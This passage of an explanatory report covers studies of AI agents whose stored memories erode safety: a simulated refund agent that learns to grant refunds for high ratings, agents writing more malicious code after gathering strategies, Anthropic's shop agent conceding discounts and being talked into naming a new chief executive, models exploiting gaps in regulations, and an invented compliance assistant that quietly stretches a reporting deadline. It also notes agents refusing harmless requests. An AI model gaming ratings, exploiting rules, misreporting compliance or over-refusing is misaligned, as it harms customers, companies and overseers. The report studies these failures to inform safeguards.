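Suppose 95% of customers who get a refund give a score of at least 90, but only 30% of those who are correctly told they are too late do so. The agent's memory would then accurately show that refunds succeed about three times as often as explanations. But these scores measure whether customers were pleased, not whether Larkfield owed them money. As with Calder's borrowers, only the people who are refused complain.

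The stored record also has a wider effect than the original decision. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. They argue that if an update worked once, that is evidence that it is useful but does not give the agent permission to apply it more broadly. Larkfield had authorised only single exceptions and had not approved a new time limit.

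### The misevolution experiments

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for an agent's self-improvement going wrong in ways nobody intended. Its main test of memory had 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received six past interactions that the researchers had written, three successes and three failures, and then a new request. In the customer-service example, the agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the new request was only a question about the exchange policy.

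The researchers tested seven models, including Qwen3-235B and leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge assessed the answers. In more than 60% of cases, the leading models chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the customer or the company. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini most often. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

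None of the models made a harmful choice without the memory. This is more informative than the 60%, because it shows that the models could handle the requests and that the past cases changed their answers. The researchers wrote the memories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong.

Shao and colleagues also started an agent with an empty memory and let it build up over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers, who described a problem or asked about a policy but were told not to request a refund. After each reply, an evaluator gave a score and comments, which went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten questions.

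The agent's answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when their safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable customer a refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

This matches the Larkfield story closely, but the measurement is coarse. With ten test questions, one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. The scoring is also puzzling, because in the paper's appendix the evaluator is instructed to give a high score only if a sales representative lies about a product. Those instructions seem to be meant for a sales scenario, but if the refund simulation used them too, its ratings had little to do with good service. Real customers don't rate service that way, though most would presumably rate a refund above an explanation.

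In a separate programming experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and drew strategies from them. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. Some of the change may come from the wording around the strategies, which encouraged the agent to use them to complete the current task. The agent without the strategies had no such encouragement.

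### Gradual decline and sudden shifts

The same study found that safety also declined gradually in models that learned by updating their own parameters, whereas the refund agent only added records to a memory. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on coding tasks they had generated themselves. Over 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten, the share of harmful requests they answered safely trended downwards. A short round of safety training afterwards raised this share for one such model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

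A cumulative-sum test could catch a slow decline like this, but an alarm about a sudden shift might come too late. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day with one shared memory, ten rounds pass in about a quarter of an hour. A hard daily cap on total refund value would limit the loss while somebody investigates.

It isn't always clear whether a change was abrupt or gradual. Shao and colleagues call the refund shift abrupt in their main text, but in the appendix they write that the agent gradually developed a preference for refunds. Both could be true, because refund records may accumulate slowly and have little effect until they make up most of the few cases the software retrieves.

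### When all the experience is harmless

Larkfield might try to prevent this by storing only cases that a supervisor has approved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents gather experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents were given the stored experience.

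| Model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 76 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 | 73 | 20.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

All seven models became less safe on both tests. When the agents kept adding experience as they worked, their rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high. No model returned to its initial level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

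Longer instructions can distract a model, so the researchers also replaced the stored experience with neutral text of the same length. With the neutral text, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with the stored experience. The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase. Retrieving more records at a time made the agents less safe, even though each record was harmless.

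Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the content of successful records, which show how to carry out a task but include very little about when to refuse. A memory full of properly approved refunds would have the same gap. Larkfield's agent would learn from it how to find the order, confirm the fault and send the money, but would see few examples of a customer who should get nothing.

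Some of the measured decline in safety reflects greater competence rather than weaker safeguards. Among the household cases in which experience turned a safe response by Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an unsafe one, 39% occurred mainly because the experience fixed the format of its output. In these cases, the model had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because of a formatting problem.

Adding refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too. At a shop, this would mean turning away customers whose headphones really were faulty.

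### Small refunds and automatic approval

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose memories mix correct and misleading records. In one customer-service example, a manager says that minor disputes take up too much staff time. Drawing on past small refunds, the agent recommends approving any refund under 15 to 20 yuan (two or three US dollars) without investigation.

This could be a sensible rule, since investigating a two-dollar claim costs more than two dollars. But customers might discover the threshold and make many small claims, and the record of past refunds contains no evidence of this because the rule didn't exist then. Larkfield's managers could reasonably accept this risk, but they should do so knowingly. In this example they would, because the agent proposes the rule to a person, whereas the time limit changed without a proposal.

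In another example, the agent becomes stricter. After reading forum posts about dishonest customers, it writes a procedure that automatically declines certain refund requests from anyone who has returned more than 15% of their orders. A cost report would show the declined refunds as a saving.

The benchmark has 108 question-and-answer cases in seven fields, including customer service, and 83 cases in which agents use software tools. Each case runs for three rounds, and the agent's answers go into its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises safe answers that have a drawback. Xie and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three versions of Qwen3. For three of the nine models, the table gives the percentage of answers to the question-and-answer cases that were harmful or misleading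 in each round.

| Model | No feedback | Biased feedback | Biased feedback, with a tool for correcting memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49, 67, 59 | 49, 73, 78 | 16, 44, 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67, 55, 55 | 66, 72, 80 | 19, 23, 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69, 69, 63 | 69, 75, 77 | 27, 32, 35 |

The misleading records did a lot of damage in the first round, but without feedback the models did not consistently get worse after that. With biased feedback, all three did. This suggests that a company should worry as much about what behaviour its ratings reward as about what its agent remembers. The correction tool, which let the models check misleading records against the web and rewrite them, helped considerably but did not stop the models from getting worse.

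Xie and colleagues planted the misleading records, so these percentages, like the 60% in the misevolution study, don't measure how often real memories go wrong. Memory also doesn't explain all the failures, because on the cases with software tools, the two Qwen models that the researchers tested without memory did about as badly as they did with it.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a post from June 2025, describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model and had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, ran the experiment with Anthropic and restocked the fridge.

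Customers asked for discounts, and Claudius gave them codes. Other customers remembered those discounts and cited them to get their own prices reduced, so one concession became a precedent for the next. Claudius also gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

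The shop lost money, though Anthropic doesn't separate the cost of the discounts from the cost of other mistakes. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large order of metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid for them. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

The agents in the memory experiments held on too firmly to what had worked before, whereas Claudius couldn't keep to a decision it had just made. Anthropic suspected that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, and called learning and memory substantial challenges in the experiment. The shop therefore shows how customers can persuade an agent to relax its rules, but not how remembering one refund can lead an agent to grant refunds routinely.

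### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (December 2025) reports that Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It received software for tracking customers, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

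The experimenters also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop lost the full revenue from each one.

Anthropic gives no totals, so this example uses invented figures to show how the changes could combine. Suppose every item costs $10 and every discount is 25%.

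| Concession | Before | Cost | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | $250 | 20 | $50 |
| Free items | 10 | $100 | 5 | $50 |
| Refunds | 10 | $100 | 30 | $300 |
| Store credits | 10 | $100 | 20 | $200 |
| Total | | $550 | | $600 |

A manager who watched only discounts would see a great success, even though the total cost of concessions rose by 9%. If there had been fewer refunds and credits at the start, the total would have fallen. A limit on the combined value of all concessions would settle whether the change was acceptable, as a limit on missed losses in pounds would have at Calder.

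Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started making money despite its new manager, and says that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. If an organisation has one agent approve another's exceptions and both run on the same model, the approval is not an independent check.

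Customers could also influence who Claudius treated as being in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. After someone suggested naming the manager after another employee, Mihir, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The experimenters had to restore Cash as chief executive. Requiring approval for exceptions offers little protection if an agent's own conversations can determine who may give it.

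Written procedures helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting for it, which led to higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic offers. Better instructions reduced the unwise discounts. Anthropic also notes that its employees had started to tire of asking for discounts, so some of the improvement came from fewer requests.

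### Safeguards on what an agent learns

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Shao and colleagues told agents that past cases were for reference only and that they must decide independently. In the 40-case test, harmful choices fell from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. In the programming experiment, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% for agents without memory. An improvement of this size is worth having, but Larkfield couldn't rely on it.

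A stronger safeguard tests each update before the agent may keep it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that learned from simulated trading and recorded what they learned as skill documents. With open acceptance, the agent could save new versions freely, while with safeguards a new version had to show an improvement without making earlier results worse. The researchers then tested every version on unseen tasks.

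| Result on unseen tasks | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Share of accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |

If the first two rows are shares of the same decisions, over 1,000 decisions the safeguards prevent 62 harmful updates and miss 165 improvements. They are worthwhile if a harmful update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an improvement does good. "Harmful" here means worse trading results, so the figures don't apply directly to refunds. At Larkfield, the safeguards would probably be worthwhile, because a bad refund rule applies to every later customer until somebody notices it, while the agent can propose a missed improvement again next month.

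The tests agreed with results on unseen tasks about 56% of the time with or without the safeguards, so the safeguards did not make them any better at predicting which updates would work. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards provide stability mainly by accepting fewer updates. A company that wants both stability and improvement would therefore need tests that are more accurate as well as stricter.

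The same experiments also tested agents on a pattern that held for three trading episodes and then changed. Agents did not reliably revise the old rule under any of the methods after two episodes of new evidence. A similar failure at Larkfield would be an agent that learned to be generous with one faulty batch of earbuds and stayed generous after the manufacturer had fixed the fault.

Repair is the least studied part. Larkfield might find and delete the record from day 41, but by then thirty later refunds may have copied it, each with its own high-scoring record. Chen and colleagues point out that stopping one bad refund doesn't show that its cause has gone. They found little evidence on whether developers can remove the later records, or on whether the behaviour returns once the agent resumes learning.

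Larkfield could reduce the need for repair by storing the reason for each exception and an expiry date with the case. It could also keep the 30-day check in software outside the agent, so that a refund after day 30 requires an exception code whatever the agent's memory contains. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, testing changes before they go live, and keeping an earlier safe version ready to restore. They don't measure how well these safeguards work together.

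### What a simulation or a small shop can show

Several research groups, using different memory systems and many models, found that stored experience can make agents act less safely. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the experiments don't show how often it happens in large deployments, and none involved a real company whose agent loosened its refund rules through memory.

The problem could be smaller or larger in large deployments. A big retailer can enforce refund limits in its payment software and has accountants who watch the totals. Most of its customers want a faulty product fixed, whereas Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent for fun. But customers can share a successful trick online, and if the agent uses one shared memory, a precedent set with one customer can spread to all of them.

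Volume also makes small changes expensive. If a company handles a million conversations a month and the share ending in a £30 refund rises from 5% to 6%, it pays an extra £300,000 a month. No single conversation would look wrong, and a faulty batch of products could produce the same rise. To check whether the agent has changed, the company could give it the same refund requests every day, much like Calder's monthly rerun of old applications.

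Anthropic argues for real trials on the fair grounds that simulations didn't prepare it for the variety of situations its shop would face. For example, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test versions of the shop from both phases, and they too found ways to get free goods.

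### Whether newer models do better

Newer models probably do better at running a shop. Claudius improved greatly between the two posts, but its model, tools, instructions and customers all changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model.

The memory experiments are less encouraging. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of harmful choices among the seven models in the misevolution study. In MemEvoBench, it started with a much lower rate of harmful or misleading answers than most other models, but after three rounds of biased feedback its rate reached 78%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the fewest harmful web requests in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but stored experience raised its rate by about a third, as it did for GPT-4o.

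All the models in those three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may be better at recognising that a past refund was an exception. But a model can only recognise this if the record contains the reason, and a company that upgrades its agent will probably keep the old memory. Larkfield's new model would start with a record of hundreds of successful refunds that doesn't mention day 41.

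## Automated readings of the law, from Robodebt to language models

Larkfield's refund agent drifted away from a rule that its managers had got right. An organisation can also misread the law from the start and apply the mistake consistently. Australia's government did this between 2015 and 2019 through Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Officials settled on a reading of the law, and simple software, not AI, applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. Language models can produce the reading as well as apply it.

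### A year's pay divided by 26

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds figures for what they earned over a whole year. The Department of Human Services wanted to use the yearly figures to find people who had under-reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, drawing on the findings of a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry that reported in 2023:

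1. The software took a person's pay for the year and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person failed to prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Mia is a hypothetical casual worker who picks fruit for half the year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. In the other 13 she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

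| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual | According to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights Mia appears to owe A$5,850, although she reported every dollar correctly.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. An expert who advised the Royal Commission wrote in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He also counted more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 that encouraged people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, the kind of work for which averaging was least accurate.

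The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so Mia might have had to find payslips that were at least five years old. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the scheme in effect made recipients disprove a debt that the government should have had to prove. A lawyer it quoted said that a yearly figure can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, which the law required the government to establish.

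### Advice that did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to a Cabinet spending committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget, and the committee approved it.

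The scheme drew heavy public criticism in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. By the Royal Commission's account, officials had given the Ombudsman a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. It also found that officials had falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014.

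The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no such finding against the other four. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

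People who challenged their debts sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-level tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme was running. The software kept producing new debts by the same method, because each decision could correct only one person's debt. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

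The Cabinet committee had the authority to refuse the scheme but lacked the necessary information. The Ombudsman asked the right question but received a misleading answer. The tribunals understood the legal problem but decided one case at a time.

### The cost of one reading

Officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but relatively seldom, according to LSJ. Each officer then had to decide case by case whether to use it, and a colleague handling the next file could decide differently. Once the method was built into the software, officers no longer had to make that decision for each case.

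According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. Some people went without food to pay. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

In November 2020 the government settled a class action, agreeing to repay A$751 million that it had collected, by The Conversation's figures, and to pay A$112 million in interest. TRT World gives the repayments as more than A$720 million. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) says about half of the victims would have received less than A$100 from the A$112 million.

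Evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Announcing the agreement for the government in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. With up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, the total is up to A$548.5 million. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside parts of its orders on the first settlement and approved the new one.

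The New Daily (2026) puts the overall cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes debts the government cancelled without collecting them, since the repayments and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.4 billion.

### Asking a language model what a word means

Some judges have consulted language models about the law. US courts often ask how an ordinary English speaker would understand a word in a contract or statute. The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He argued that models learn from so much everyday writing that they can predict how people normally use words. In a later case he described them more cautiously, as one aid among several.

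Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance claims based on real policies. Each claim depended on the meaning of a word or phrase. The researchers asked 15 models about each claim in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. One version asked whether the policy covered the customer, "yes or no". Others reversed the order of the options, added a "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The models were GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo.

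A model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 claims. With the plain yes-or-no question, three small models each gave the same answer to every claim. The share of claims that the largest Llama model treated as covered shifted by more than 40 percentage points when the wording changed from "do you agree that the customer is covered" to "do you agree that the customer is not covered".

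The figure of nine out of 2,070 makes the models look worse than they were. Many of the models were small, and one of the nine wordings asked whether the model disagreed that somebody was *not* covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4 did respectably, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims, though the other 13 would still matter to a compliance department.

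The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 American volunteers, about 30 of whom had judged each claim. With the plain question, GPT-4's answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered, the best result of any model. They then used the human answers to find the best cut-off for turning GPT-4's probabilities into a yes or no. With that cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

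GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong. In one claim, a sculptor filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the view that it did.

### What newer models change

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond reading text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument was about the benefits of reading so much text. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about current models. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues summarise, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, its answers were fairly stable when the question was reworded, but they still did not match human judgments well. *Speaking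 of Language* (2026) similarly reports that leading models are generally less sensitive to wording than small ones but still give some implausible answers.

A reasoning step doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial models with such a step which side should win a legal case, and some answers changed when the researchers repeated exactly the same question.

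Models did better in other comparisons. Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of ordinary people on 78% of questions from real court cases, which he considered at least as good as the courts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses Jonathan Choi's data on GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' answers were 20 to 24 percentage points away from the average human answer, compared with 21 to 23 points for a typical person's answer.

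On those figures, asking a model is about as good as asking one member of the public. Asking 100 people would be much better, because their errors would mostly cancel out. Asking several models may not help as much, since *Generative Gap Filling* also finds that models agree with each other much more than people do.

### When a rule has two reasonable readings

Agreement between models can hide disagreement about what a rule means. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that three trained examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. The examiners and models agreed where the marking rules were explicit. For some answers, the rules did not say how to treat a missing legal citation. Two examiners read the rules one way and the third read them another way, and both readings were reasonable. Twenty-two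 of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the minority's.

Someone who consulted only the models would conclude that the rule was clear. A company that asks about an unclear rule needs to know that a regulator might take the other view, so it can choose the safer reading or ask first. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), which is named for this problem, notes that most critics of Newsom's method ask whether a model can find the right answer, and less often whether there is only one.

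A better test would compare the whole range of answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) does this with 25 questions about what amount would be reasonable in a legal setting, because such questions have no single correct number. Compliance staff face similar questions whenever a rule says "promptly" or "within a reasonable time".

### Models that find gaps in rules

An assistant's reading of a rule can also become biased if the company rewards it for certain answers. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied this in 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations and removed the fixes that authorities had later made to close known gaps. They planted gaps in the other 40, half of which were set in fictional worlds.

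The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by rewarding it for plans that scored well under the rules. They didn't tell it to look for gaps, but its plans exploited gaps corresponding to 61.25% of the real fixes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known fix. Four other open models found between 46% and 52%. The models rarely refused, since nobody had asked for anything obviously harmful. When asked to criticise their own strategies, the models flagged only 37% of the gaps.

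It is less clear that the training was responsible. The same model without the training found 53.75% given as many attempts, and it did better than the trained version in the fictional worlds, by 60.6% to 52.1%. The model may also have read about the reforms to the real regulations. This isn't very reassuring, because it suggests that an ordinary model with a score to maximise will find many of the gaps without that training.

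Another language model ran the simulations and judged the matches, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real-world damage. They also suggest that a government could use such a model to find gaps in a draft rule before it takes effect, with experts checking each one.

A compliance department could accidentally create the same pressure by rating an assistant on how many projects it clears. The assistant would then score best by choosing readings that fit a rule's wording but ignore its purpose.

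### A deadline that stays at five days

Calder Loans, the invented lender, uses an AI compliance assistant that saves its answers and consults them later. Suppose the law requires Calder to report a serious data error within five working days of "becoming aware" of it.

On a Monday in March, a customer complains that a letter contains somebody else's name. On Wednesday, Calder's privacy team confirms that 300 letters went to the wrong people. The assistant tells the branch that Calder became aware on Wednesday, so the report is due the following Wednesday. This reading is slightly generous but defensible, since one odd letter could have been an isolated slip. The assistant saves a short version of it, in which the five days start when the privacy team confirms the error.

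In May, another customer sends photographs of forty other people's statements. This complaint is specific, but the privacy team is short of staff and takes eight working days to confirm it. The assistant finds the March answer, cites it and counts the five days from confirmation. In July, it treats a manager's signature on the final investigation report as the confirmation and cites both earlier answers.

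| | Five days start | Deadline, in working days after the complaint | Earlier answers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest reading | When the customer complains | 5 | None |
| March | When the privacy team confirms, on day 2 | 7 | None |
| May | When the privacy team confirms, on day 8 | 13 | 1 |
| July | When a manager signs, on day 15 | 20 | 2 |

By October, sixty answers use the manager's signature. Someone asks the assistant to update the compliance manual, and it describes the signature as Calder's established practice.

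The law, the manual and every answer still give the deadline as five working days. Similarly, JPMorgan's limit was still $95 million after the bank halved the risk measure it applied to. Calder's monthly report shows that it met every deadline.

Staff could speed this up by rewording their questions. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome keeps rephrasing until the model gives the answer they want. If each wording has an independent 20% chance of producing the lenient answer, five wordings have a 67% chance of producing it at least once. If the employee keeps only that answer, the record won't show the others.

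Courts also rely on earlier decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that an earlier case counts because its facts resemble the new ones in a way that matters, and that the two sides argue about whether they do. In a court, somebody would have pointed out that the March complaint was vague and the May complaint was not. But Calder's software retrieves the March answer because the questions look alike, and nobody argues the other side. The sixty answers look like sixty authorities, although they all depend on one judgment about one letter.

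### Where a lawyer would break the chain

The best time for a lawyer to review the assistant's answer is March, before the assistant is allowed to reuse it. She could accept the answer for that case but refuse to make it a general rule, or she could save it only for cases where the first complaint doesn't reveal a serious error. The May complaint wouldn't meet that condition, so the chain would end there.

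She could also step in when the assistant applies a saved answer to new facts, but only if the software detects that the facts are new. In May the question was almost the same as in March, and the difference was in the photographs. The last chance would be the October review of the manual, but by then Calder would already have sent dozens of late reports, and the lawyer would see sixty answers that all supported the draft.

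Reviewing only the answers that the assistant will reuse would keep the work manageable. If Calder's staff ask 1,000 questions a month and 30 answers contain a new reading of a rule, a lawyer who spends 20 minutes on each of those 30 needs ten hours a month. Reviewing all 1,000 at the same pace would take 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time lawyers.

Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would also suit a compliance assistant. The Commission wanted proposals to Cabinet to include any legal advice on whether they needed a change in the law. It wanted departments to publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. It also wanted departments to have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it,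 or to record why they had not.

Calder could apply the same three-month limit to saved answers, which amount to draft advice. If no lawyer had approved an answer by then, the assistant would have to stop using it. A lenient answer at Calder takes effect immediately without anyone approving it, whereas advice against the Robodebt scheme had no effect for years.

### The case for compliance assistants

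Without an assistant, staff at most of Calder's branches would guess, copy what they did last time or ask a colleague instead of asking a lawyer. An assistant can answer every question, including those that nobody would have sent to the legal department. It can do so in seconds, which matters when the deadline is only five days away.

GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 78% of questions in one study and 83% in another, and newer models are more consistent. But these studies measured how well models predict what ordinary people think a word means. A compliance answer also depends on definitions in the statute, court decisions and what the regulator has said, so neither figure is an accuracy rate for compliance advice.

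Consistency is also an advantage, but it removes the disagreement that can reveal a mistake. If forty branch managers each misread 10% of the rules, usually only about four get any one rule wrong, and someone may notice that the other 36 read it differently. If they all relied on an assistant that misreads 5% of the rules, there would be half as many mistakes, but each one would be the same in every branch.

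Calder could recreate some of that disagreement by asking the assistant each important question in several ways and sending those with split answers to a lawyer. If it had used GPT-4 on the 138 insurance claims and referred every claim with fewer than seven matching answers out of nine, a lawyer would have received 13 claims. This check takes little effort, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes however the question is worded.

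Mistakes should also be easier to correct. If a court rules that the five days start with the complaint, Calder can change one assistant in an afternoon instead of retraining forty managers. As at Larkfield, it would also need to correct any saved records that contain the mistake. Calder would then have to go back to the affected customers and the regulator. Australia's government took far longer to do that than to change the software.

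## AI developers whose models help build and grade their own safety tests

Calder's compliance assistant interprets rules that lawmakers wrote, but the companies that develop the most advanced AI models write many of their safety rules themselves. They also increasingly use those models to build and grade the tests that show whether a rule applies. Mistakes in this work could make a model look safer than it is, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

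### Thresholds, safeguards and who may amend them

A developer's safety framework usually consists of capability thresholds and safeguards. The thresholds describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, and the safeguards are the protections the developer expects to have in place once a model reaches a threshold. The thresholds roughly correspond to risk appetite and risk limits at a bank, and the safeguards are control standards.

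Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. A third covers models that people rely on heavily and that could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

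Anthropic's chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether an assessment of the models' risks is adequate, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the trust have to approve an assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

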